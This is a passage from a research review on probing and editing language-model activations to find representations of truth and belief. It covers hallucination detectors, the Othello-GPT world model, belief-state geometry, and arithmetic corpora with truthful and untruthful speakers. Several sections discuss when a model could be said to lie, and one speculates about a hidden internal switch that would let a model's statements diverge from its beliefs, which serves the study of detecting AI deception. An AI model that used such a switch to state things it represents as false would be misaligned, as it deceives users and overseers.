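Since even large models kept making errors, Hron and colleagues trained detectors to flag them, and compared two kinds of input. The sentence version takes the subject, the predicate and the model's complete answer, and classifies the answer as right or wrong. The token version takes the activations at a single token and predicts whether the error begins there. If the right answer is "Trieste" and the model writes "Tripoli", with "Tri" as a separate token, the error begins at "poli".

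They also varied how much of the network they trained. A head detector is a new output layer on top of the frozen language model, much like a probe. A full detector starts as a copy of the language model, and training adjusts all of its parameters. They trained separate detectors for each language model. For each subject and predicate in its training text, the model generated five answers, which the researchers labeled by looking them up in the graph. They used 90% of the labeled answers for training and split the rest between tuning and testing.

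Full detectors beat head detectors on every measure. In the token version, head detectors usually did a few percent better when attached to a middle layer than to the last one, which the researchers used in their main experiments. Anyone who probes only the last layer may therefore underestimate how much information about errors the activations contain.

Accuracy was a poor measure of the detectors. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Hron and colleagues therefore used precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall and lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at different thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the detector's performance in one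 number.

By this measure, the detectors for the largest and longest-trained models did worst. Hron and colleagues concluded that the more computing power goes into training a model on a fixed set of facts, the harder its remaining hallucinations are to detect.

### Are larger models' errors really harder to detect?

The conclusion depends on their statement that the area under the precision-recall curve is unaffected by how common hallucinations are. That statement is wrong. Take a detector that catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, and apply it to 1,000 answers from each of two models:

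| | Model wrong 50% of the time | Model wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| False answers caught | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct answers flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |

The detector is equally good at telling false answers from correct ones in both cases. Its precision falls because the second model gives it far more correct answers to flag by mistake. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula:

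*P* = *t* / (*t* + *f*/*r*),

where *P* is precision, *t* is the share of false answers caught, *f* is the share of correct answers flagged, and *r* is the number of false answers divided by the number of correct ones.

The same thing happens to the whole curve. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an example with one fixed classifier and two groups of cases. Its average precision, a standard estimate of the area under the curve, was 0.918 when half the cases were positive and 0.463 when 5% were. The area under its ROC curve, which plots *t* against *f*, stayed at 0.934. That area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the mix of cases.

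All of this assumes that hallucinations are the positive class, the one the detector should find. Hron and colleagues don't state this, but they describe the measure as showing how well the detectors catch hallucinations. With hallucinations as the positive class, a detector that works equally well on every model would produce the pattern they report. If correct answers were the positive class instead, a lower hallucination rate would raise the area, so a fall in it would be strong evidence for their conclusion.

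They acknowledge that the imbalance between false and correct answers strongly affected the detectors, and that they adjusted for it only by using precision-recall curves. Those curves are unsuitable for this purpose. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that precision-recall curves from test sets with different class ratios are not comparable. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) handles the problem better. The models it covers hallucinate on 44% to 77% of questions, so it uses the area under the ROC curve as its main measure and treats precision-recall areas as directly comparable only between detectors for the same model.

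No published reply appears to make this objection to Hron and colleagues or recalculate their result. A summary by researchers at Graphcore, a chip company, repeats the finding unchanged.

The finding may still be true. A larger model might get rid of its most obvious errors first and leave the subtle ones. The detectors for the best models also had fewer false answers to learn from, which could have made them worse. To find out, someone could turn the published curves into ROC curves, because each point on a precision-recall curve, together with the model's hallucination rate, fixes the false-alarm rate:

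*f* = *r* × *t* × (1 − *P*) / *P*.

For the 5% model in the table, this recovers the original 10%. If the converted curves of large and small models coincided, the lower error rate would fully explain the apparent loss of detectability.

The fall in precision, whatever its cause, matters to anyone who has to act on the flags, because with the 5% model, seven in ten flagged answers would be correct. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that a measure's purpose determines whether it should depend on how common the positive cases are. Precision is useful for planning how to use a detector, but it can't show whether one model's errors are harder to recognize than another's.

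### What the labels certify

When a model gives a false answer about a fact in its training data, the only one of Hron and colleagues' three explanations that remains is that the model failed to learn the fact or to recall it.

Kalai and Vempala mention that some writers say a model lies whenever it contradicts its training data. By that definition, every falsehood from a model trained only on consistent truths is a lie, including the 5% here. The definition does not depend on whether the model believes what it says, which the experiment with triples did not test.

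The answers that go wrong only at temperature 1.0 most resemble lies. Suppose a model gives Amari's birthplace as "Trieste" at temperature 0, but as "Porto" in one of twenty draws at temperature 1.0. "Porto" differs from the answer the model rates as most probable, so a crude test that compared the two would flag a lie, even though the difference comes only from random sampling.

For the 1.5% of answers that are wrong even at temperature 0, the model assigns the highest probability to a false object. It might still encode the correct object in some form, but every triple has the same wording and puts the subject first, so there is no other way to phrase the question that could elicit it.

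A detector that catches these errors may be responding to weak recall, for instance when the model spreads its probability over several cities, so catching them doesn't show that the model believes its answers are false. A model that lied about a fact it had stored well might show no sign of weak recall, and a detector trained on these labels could miss the lie.

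## Game worlds and hidden states: reading what a model represents and changing it

Hron and colleagues could look up whether a model's answer was right, but not whether a model that answered wrongly still encoded the right answer. Board games make this easier to study. The list of moves determines where every piece stands, so researchers can calculate the true state of the board and look for it in the model's activations. If they find it, they can change the encoded state and use the rules to work out which moves the model should predict next.

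### Othello from move lists alone

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two discs of each color in the middle. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. The player with more discs at the end wins.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on lists of Othello moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its input did not include the board or the rules, and nothing in it showed which squares are neighbors. A program generated the main corpus, which contained 20 million games of random legal moves.

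The researchers then took games the model had not seen and checked at each step whether its most probable next move was legal. It was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorization, they trained another model on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

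Next, they trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26.2% for probes trained in the same way on the same layer of the untrained network. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, so probes can partly recover the board even from the untrained network. Its random parameters preserve some information about earlier moves, and the move list directly shows which squares are occupied. Working out who owns each disc is harder, because a disc can change color many times.

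### Changing one square

To find out whether the model uses this internal board to choose its moves, Li and colleagues edited it. Here is how their method would work on a position from the start of a game, with letters for rows and numbers for columns:

1. Black has opened at C5, which turned the disc at D5 black. Black now holds C5, D4, D5 and E5, and white holds E4. White has three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6.
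2. The experimenter decides to turn D5 white and leave every other square as it is.
3. A program adjusts the activations at the last move in small steps until the probe reads D5 as white. Later layers also draw on unedited activations, which could restore the old board, so the program repeats the edit in every layer from the fourth to the eighth.
4. The experimenter applies the rules to the new board. C4 and E6 are still legal, C6 no longer is, and B5, D3 and F5 have become legal.
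5. The new board has five legal moves, so the experimenter takes the model's five most probable moves. Each illegal move among them counts as an error, and so does each legal move that is missing.

If the model chose its moves without using the board that the probe reads, it would go on predicting C6.

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests on boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 on boards that can't. The example is of the second kind, because black's first move always flips a disc and leaves white with only one. After the edits, the model averaged 0.12 errors on possible boards and 0.06 on impossible ones. Its predictions from before the edits, scored against the new boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means one wrong move in about 17 tests.

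The impossible boards provide the stronger evidence. No game in the corpus leads to them, so the model could not have memorized which moves follow.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which misread at least 20% of squares, not much better than linear probes on the untrained network. They concluded that the model did not represent the board in a simple linear form.

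Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had been less accurate because the discs were labeled black or white. When they instead labeled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, the accuracy of linear probes on the same model rose from 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that more complex probes reached with black and white labels.

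The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the model only needs to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. Suppose the activation along some direction is +1 when the current player owns D5 and −1 when the opponent does. Then +1 means that D5 is black on black's turns and white on white's turns. A linear probe for "black" gives this number the same weight on every turn, so a weight that works on black's turns gives the wrong answer on white's. A nonlinear probe can reverse the sign depending on whose turn it is.

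The right categories also made editing simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong categories. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a similar case in Sudoku, where a model represented the grid by the groups of cells that the rules apply to rather than cell by cell. A probe for true and false statements could fail in the same way if a model tracked something other than truth, such as whether a statement is typical of its source.

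### How much of the board the model uses

Some models contain a representation of the board that probes can read but the models don't use. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello models of different sizes. Even the smallest, with a single layer, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board in one-layer models about as well as in the first layer of an eight-layer model, where they identified about 91% of squares correctly. Editing the board representation changed a four-layer model's predictions in the expected way, but it did not do so in the one-layer models.

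In the eight-layer model, Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes read the board almost perfectly there. By then the model has probably finished using the board to compute the moves.

Late in the game, the model also seems to take shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 it often computed the legal moves before the layer where the complete board appeared. Few empty squares remain by then, and many of them are legal moves, so a rough rule may be enough. Late-game edits to the model's internal board still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average, so the shortcuts apparently work alongside the board rather than replacing it.

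In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model gets from the board to the moves. They found short rules that describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. In a typical rule, a certain square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is the opponent's and the one after that is the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move. When they switched off the neurons for one such pattern, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its earlier value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern did. The tenfold difference suggests that the neurons do what the rules describe. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so the model must have other ways of finding it.

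In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious doubt by testing what a model relies on when it learns something new. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few examples and looked at its guesses for other games, repeating this with many sets of labels. A model that learned in terms of boards would give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and often different labels to games that lead to different boards. Instead, the model tended to group together boards with the same legal moves.

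This is consistent with the probe results, because the whole board can be present in the activations while new learning draws mainly on the part that determines the legal moves. But it limits how far the board counts as a belief, meaning something a model uses across contexts, because Othello-GPT uses the board to predict legal moves but not clearly for anything else.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition of the term. A simple function must be able to read the state of the world from the network's activations, and the world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the same state directly from the input. Good performance isn't enough, since a program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table. By this standard, Othello-GPT's record of who owns each disc counts as learned,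 but its record of which squares are empty hardly does, because that follows directly from the move list.

### Errors that remain in fully known worlds

How well a model learns the rules depends on its corpus. Li and colleagues also trained Othello-GPT on championship games, and 5.17% of its moves were illegal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested both versions on games that departed from their expected course. The model trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so their games do not show which of the avoided moves are illegal.

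Predicting further ahead is harder too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that all learned similar representations of the board. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of the models' next moves were illegal. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

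A model with a low error rate can still have large gaps in its world model. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and had a program play against them, choosing the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the models was safe from such attacks. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, the program provoked an illegal reply in 97% of games, compared with 17% when the opponent instead played the moves that the model itself rated most probable.

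Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of these models, the board state their probes decoded had no causal role in the predictions. However, they decoded it from the last layer, where Hazineh and colleagues' edits also had no effect in Othello, so the chess models may still use a representation of the board in their middle layers.

Transformers also make errors in much smaller worlds. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, Potapov (2026) trained transformers from scratch to predict where a player ends up in a maze, given a complete map. On mazes of 3 by 3 squares, about 2,200 examples were enough for perfect one-move predictions. On mazes of 4 by 5 squares with the same rules, the same number of examples gave 83% accuracy, and reaching 100% took about 6,800. In mazes with rivers that carry the player along, accuracy was still only 96% after 10,500 examples. A different design with a two-dimensional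 workspace for the map raised accuracy on a four-move task from 97.9% to 100%.

Potapov suspects that the ordinary transformers learn a patchwork of local rules, but did not examine their internals. These models were trained on only thousands of examples, compared with 20 million games for Othello-GPT, so too little training may explain some of the errors.

Systems that control simple machines show the same gap between performance and understanding, though they are not language models. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined three such systems on tasks like balancing a pole. They tested whether each system's prediction of its future internal state matched the state it later formed. None passed this test, although some did very well at the tasks.

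### Worlds with an exact degree of belief

The moves in an Othello game determine the board. In other worlds the evidence is incomplete, and the best a model can do is assign the right probability to each possible state. Researchers can calculate these probabilities if they know the program that generated the text.

Suppose a program has two hidden states, A and B. It prints the letter x 80% of the time in state A and 20% of the time in state B, and otherwise prints y. After each letter, it has a 10% chance of switching states. A model is given the letters but never the state.

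Before the first letter, both states are equally likely. If the first letter is x, the probability of state A rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The program may then switch, so the probability that it is in state A for the next letter is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Repeating these two steps gives the exact belief after any text:

| Letters so far | Probability of state A for the next letter | Probability that the next letter is x |
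|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| x | 74% | 64% |
| x x | 84% | 70% |
| x x y | 55% | 53% |

The calculation also predicts what an edit should do. If *b* is the probability of state A, the next letter is x with probability 0.2 + 0.6*b*. If an experimenter edits the activations after "x x" so that they represent a 20% probability of state A instead of 84%, the model's probability for x should fall from 70% to 32%. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses the same principle. If an edit makes a model represent one hidden state with certainty, the model's output should match that state's letter probabilities exactly.

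*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. The researchers trained a small transformer on the process's output, calculated the exact belief after every possible sequence and used linear regression to read that belief from the activations. The beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered it closely. It also worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences.

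The regression might still have recovered only the model's prediction for the next letter. In the two-state example, that prediction can't be distinguished from the belief, since each determines the other. They can be distinguished in other processes, such as a program that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the sequence was "01", and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if it was "10".

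Shai and colleagues trained another transformer on a more complex process of this kind, with 36 beliefs. The distances between the beliefs they read from its activations matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between the next-letter predictions (R² = 0.31). The model had therefore encoded information about letters beyond the next one. The final layer lacked this information, and the researchers recovered it only by combining the activations of all layers.

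Transformers can also keep such beliefs up to date over sequences longer than those they trained on. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), the uncertainty of a model with 2.68 million parameters stayed close to the exact value on sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training.

### An accurate probe that changes nothing

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model used the beliefs they had read. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same trained Mess3 network. Ordinary linear regression, the method Shai and colleagues had used, read the belief almost perfectly, but editing the activations along the directions it found had practically no effect on the output. A second probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, had a reading error about 40 times as large, but edits along its directions changed the output mostly as the calculation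 predicted.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. After the activations have been split into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

*w* = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty).

Suppose one direction has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the belief. Without a penalty, it gets a weight of 0.5. Another direction, with a variance of 0.00001 and a covariance of 0.001, gets a weight of 100 and dominates the probe, even if the model doesn't use it. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.48 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

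Testing a probe on new data does not reliably expose this problem. On held-out Mess3 sequences, the ordinary probe still read the belief about ten times as accurately as the penalized one. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how well the edits work.

They found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, with people's birth years. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth shifted to match. Edits with the ordinary probe left the error as large as it was with no edit, while edits with the penalized probe roughly halved it. The results come from only one pretrained model, and the theory covers probes for quantities such as probabilities and years, whereas truth probes usually sort statements into two classes. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat an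 accurate probe as evidence of belief until someone has tried an edit.

### Tracking evidence for a hidden cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) report the most detailed test of this kind in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two, the children, each match the parent with probability *p*. The three symbols are shuffled, so one or both children often come before the parent, and the model has to predict the parent from them. There are three sets of symbols, or contexts, with *p* at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

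The exact belief is easiest to express in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of plus to the probability of minus. Each plus child adds ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) to the log-odds, and each minus child subtracts the same amount. With *p* = 0.8, one plus child makes a plus parent four times as likely as a minus one, so the log-odds are 1.39 and the probability of plus is 80%. A second plus child doubles the log-odds to 2.77, which raises the probability to 94%. If the two children differ, their evidence cancels out and the probability is 50%.

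For one context per model, the researchers left every example of predicting the parent from both children out of the training data. The model could still learn what a single child implied about the parent in that context, but it had to learn how to combine two children from the other contexts. It partly succeeded, giving the right log-odds from one child but less than double those log-odds from two that agreed.

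Mohammadpour and Franke then looked for the belief inside the models. After the attention step, they found a direction that takes three values: positive, negative, and zero when the children disagree. The value is the same for one plus child as for two. The final normalization step adds the strength of the evidence by amplifying the signal more when there are two children. A probe that read only this direction would show which way the evidence points but not how strong it is.

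Finally, they edited the direction and checked how this changed the predictions for both the parent and the child still to come. Bayes' rule relates the two predictions. With *p* = 0.8, if an edit raises the probability of a plus parent to 90%, the probability of a plus child should become 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The models' predictions followed this relation closely across the range of edits. This test is more demanding than Othello-GPT's, because an edit that only made the parent's plus symbol more probable would not change the prediction for the child by the right amount. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that the findings don't transfer directly to large models.

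### Beliefs without statements

In the best of these experiments, researchers can read a model's belief, compare it with the correct value and change it with predictable effects on the output. This is a stronger test of belief than the one Ren and colleagues use, which relies on the model's own answers.

None of these models can be honest or dishonest, however, because they make no statements about their beliefs. If Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move while a probe reads the board correctly, it has got the rules wrong or used a bad shortcut, but it hasn't claimed that a white disc is black. Mohammadpour and Franke's models do name the hidden cause, but only as a prediction of the next symbol, and training pushes that prediction to match the evidence. No text in the corpus misreports the cause, so the models have no examples of misreporting to learn from.

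In *MetaOthello* (2026), models trained on several versions of Othello with different rules used the same representation of the board for every version. A small separate feature determined which rules they followed in positions where the rules conflicted. A model that lies could have a similar structure, with one set of beliefs and a switch that determines whether its statements agree with them. Looking for such a switch requires a corpus that contains statements, some of them false.

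## Arithmetic written by truthful and untruthful speakers

In a controlled corpus of true and false statements, each statement can come from a speaker, a source with its own rate of telling the truth. To predict the text well, a model has to learn which speakers tend to be right. Whether the model itself treats any of their conflicting statements as true is a separate question.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used a program to write 10,000 articles for an imaginary encyclopedia, each a list of ten propositions by a single author. A third of the authors believed only the propositions in set A, a third only those in set B, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary) on the articles without telling it who wrote them. By the fifth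 token of an article, a linear probe could identify the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's initial summary to the average for A authors, the network wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

The network's articles contradict one another, just as the encyclopedia's do. Andreas therefore sees no reason to expect such a model to hold beliefs of its own, since the only beliefs in it are those of the authors it imitates.

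*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, by Joshi, Rando and colleagues, applies this idea to truth. No source on the web is right about everything, but reliable sources may resemble each other, for instance in their formal style or in the facts they agree on. A model could learn to group them, and then predict that a reliable source will be right even on a topic that source never discusses in the training data. Joshi and colleagues call what such a group has in common a persona. They also report signs of a truthful persona in a pretrained model, but they control the training corpus only in their arithmetic experiment. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) traces the idea from Andreas to the persona selection model, a recent proposal from Anthropic that further training turns a model into an assistant by selecting and refining one of the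 many characters it learned in pretraining.

### One equation, two answers

Every operator in the arithmetic corpus has two meanings, and the program picks one of them at random to be the true one. Suppose the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction. Then 3 op 2 is 5 if the speaker tells the truth and 1 if not. To write a line, the program picks a speaker *a*, an operator and two numbers *x* and *y*, all with equal probability, and prints

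*a* | *x* op *y* = *z*,

where *z* is the true result with probability *p*(*a*, op) and the false result otherwise.

If speaker A has *p* = 0.9 for this operator, the line reads "A | 3 op 2 = 5" nine times out of ten and "A | 3 op 2 = 1" the rest of the time. For a speaker C with *p* = 0.1, the proportions are reversed. A model that has learned both the operator and the speakers should give 5 a probability of 90% after A and 10% after C. If A and C were the only speakers, a model that did not distinguish between them would give 5 a probability of 50%.

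Joshi and colleagues drew each *p* at random, between 0.8 and 1 for truthful speakers and between 0 and 0.2 for untruthful ones, so no speaker is completely reliable or completely unreliable. They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on such lines, with a separate token for each speaker, operator and digit.

### Consistent and scattered speakers

To test whether a model needs a group of truthful speakers, the researchers compared two kinds of corpus. Both had four speakers and between 8 and 20 operators. Each meaning added its own fixed number to *x* + *y*, so 3 op 2 might be 17 under the true meaning and 45 under the false one. With eight operators, the speakers could look like this:

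| Speaker | Consistent corpus | Scattered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A | truthful on all eight | truthful on 1 and 2 only |
| B | truthful on all eight | truthful on 3 and 4 only |
| C | untruthful on all eight | truthful on 5 and 6 only |
| D | untruthful on all eight | truthful on 7 and 8 only |

Joshi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the model's answer would be true. They trained each probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. The probes scored higher with the consistent corpus for every number of operators. With the scattered corpus, the scores varied more from run to run. The researchers concluded that a model can separate true from false only if the truthful speakers form a group.

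The probe results are weak evidence for this, because the researchers held out operators but not speakers. In the consistent corpus, a probe only has to recognize A and B to know that the answer will probably be true. It can do this from the speaker's token, which the model needs anyway to predict the answer, without any shared representation of truthfulness. In the scattered corpus, the speaker's name is no help with a new operator, so the same probe would fail. A better test would train the probe on speakers A and C and test it on B and D.

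The corpora also differ in their share of true answers. On average, half the answers in the consistent corpus are true. In the scattered corpus, at most about 30% are, because at most one speaker is truthful on any operator. This changes the accuracy a probe could reach by guessing.

### What a speaker would say about a new operator

A second experiment tests the idea more directly. It has seven speakers and four operators, but speakers D, E, F and G never use the fourth operator in the training text. In the consistent version, A and B are truthful on all four operators and C on none. On the three operators that the other four speakers use, D is always untruthful, G is always truthful, and E and F are mixed.

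For this experiment, Joshi and colleagues designed more complicated operators with unrelated meanings. For one operator, the true result is the first two digits of *x* + *x*, and the false result is the last digit of *x* + *y* plus the first two digits of *y*. With *x* = 37 and *y* = 58, the true answer is 74 and the false answer is 5 + 58 = 63.

When G uses the fourth operator for the first time, a model that ignored the speaker and reproduced the frequencies in its text would give the true answer about 63% of the time, the average for A, B and C. If the model treated G like A and B, it would give the true answer about 90% of the time, and if it treated D like C, about 10%.

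Over ten runs with different operator definitions, the model predicted mostly true answers for G and mostly false answers for D. Its predictions for E and F varied much more. The result for D is more informative than the result for G because most of the text about the fourth operator is true, so only D's record on other operators could have led the model to predict false answers.

In the scattered version, A, B and C were each truthful on two of the four operators, with little overlap. The model predicted mostly false answers for G, although G was truthful on the other three operators. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the speaker most similar to G, who was untruthful on the fourth operator. In both versions, the model seems to have generalized from similar speakers, which produced true answers only when truthful speakers resembled each other.

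The result also depends on how simple the speakers are. Joshi and colleagues point out that their truthful speakers agree on nearly everything, while reliable real people sometimes disagree. Their training data also identifies the speaker with a token at the start of each line, whereas a model trained on web text has to infer the speaker from the text. The token looks like the less serious simplification, since Andreas's network inferred the type of author without one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, also found that a model can separate true from false statements without speaker tokens.

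### Both answers are in the activations

When the model gives a false answer for D, has it worked out the true one as well? To find out, Joshi and colleagues trained two linear probes on the last layer of the model from the consistent version. One predicted the true answer and the other the false answer, whichever the model was going to give. To keep the task small, each probe predicted only the first digit at which the two answers differ, such as 7 for 74 and 6 for 63. Control probes tried to predict the answer to a different operator. These are the results for the fourth operator:

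| Speaker | True answer | Control | False answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, untruthful | 92.7% | 47.8% | 96.4% | 24.6% |
| E, mixed | 91.9% | 45.4% | 94.7% | 25.0% |
| F, mixed | 97.8% | 45.3% | 90.8% | 25.0% |
| G, truthful | 100% | 46.3% | 79.3% | 23.9% |

Both answers can be read for every speaker, far more accurately than the control answers. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then picks one according to the speaker's persona. They suggest this might explain why fine-tuning can so easily make models more truthful, since it would only need to change which answer the model picks.

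The controls may make the gap look larger than it is. The researchers picked the operator for each control answer at random. If they picked a new one for every example, the probe could not have learned which operator's answer to predict, and it would have scored poorly even if the model had computed every operator's answer.

A bigger problem is that the model has to represent both answers to predict the corpus well. No speaker is completely truthful, so when a truthful speaker is talking, a model that predicts well should give the true answer a probability of about 90% and the false one about 10%. The activations in the last layer determine these probabilities, so they must mark both answers as far more likely than any other. The probe for the false answer may only be detecting the model's second most likely answer. This would also explain why the false answer is harder to read for G than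 for D.

The model probably computes both answers, but this shows only that it has learned to predict unreliable speakers. A more informative experiment would use speakers who either always or never tell the truth. Predicting an always truthful speaker doesn't require the false answer, so if probes could still read it, especially in an earlier layer, that would be much better evidence that the model computes both answers before choosing between them.

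### Why the true answer inside the model is not yet a belief

The probe results can't show which answer the model believes, or whether it believes either. When the model answers 63 for speaker D, finding 74 with a probe doesn't show that the model believes 74 and is lying, because a probe can usually find 63 when the model answers 74 for speaker G. By the same reasoning, the model would then believe 63 and be lying whenever it told the truth.

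The corpus also gives the model little reason to prefer the true answer. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" on every meaning in the consistent four-speaker corpus, A and B would become the untruthful speakers and C and D the truthful ones, but the text would stay the same. A model can therefore learn from this text that there are two groups of speakers, but not which group is truthful. In the seven-speaker corpus, the true meaning of the fourth operator is more common, so a model that prefers it might just be favoring the more common meaning. Joshi and colleagues also chose meanings of similar difficulty. They list this as a limitation because true answers in real text may be easier or harder to model than false ones.

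*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer, be coherent across related statements, and work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. The requirements are meant for a representation that marks a claim as true or false. In the arithmetic model, the probes find two candidate answers but nothing that marks which one is true. The model may well mark which answer the current speaker is likely to give, but that is information about the speaker, not about whether the answer is true.

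Herrmann and Levinstein also note that a model trained on synthetic data could have very inaccurate beliefs. It may then be better to ask what it would be reasonable for the model to believe given its training text. When that text comes from four speakers split evenly into two camps, the reasonable attitude is to have no opinion.

Evidence that the model treats the two answers differently would help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a difference in pretrained models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, a sum is right if its first digit is one too high, so Bob accepts 371 + 214 = 685. Probes trained only on prompts with Alice usually still identified the true answer when the name was Bob, and the best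 method closed 89% of the gap between its scores in untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, some probes matched the model's output instead.

This shows that the true answer can remain readable when the model outputs a different one. In the reverse test, however, probes trained to predict Bob's answers did not simply follow the model's output when the name changed to Alice. This suggests that Bob's false answers also remained readable to some extent, as in the arithmetic model. Unlike that model, the pretrained models had a reason to favor the correct answer, because they had learned ordinary arithmetic before they were trained on Bob's answers.

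Joshi and colleagues did not edit their model's activations, which could have shown whether the model uses the information the probes detect. If the model has an internal variable for truthfulness, reversing it while G is speaking should change the answer from 74 to 63. The same edit should also produce untruthful answers for other operators and other truthful speakers. This would show how the model chooses an answer, but not which answer it believes.

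In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe by editing a model's activations. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, split its activations into separate features, and removed small groups of them. Removing features that both the truth probe and the model's output were sensitive to changed 10.5% of the answers on average. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In a separate count, 86 of 90 changes were from "true" to "false", whichever answer was correct, so the edit pushed the model toward answering "false" and did not make it more honest.

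A belief should also affect what the model does next. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, a pretrained model, to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They attributed a claim to the model, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagree. The model defended the claim 65% of the time when it was true and the figure would have accepted it, but only 14% of the time when it was false and the figure would have believed it. The model could therefore speak as Darwin without defending all of Darwin's beliefs equally. But another version, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, defended false claims that fitted its new character more often (56%) than ordinary true ones (35%).

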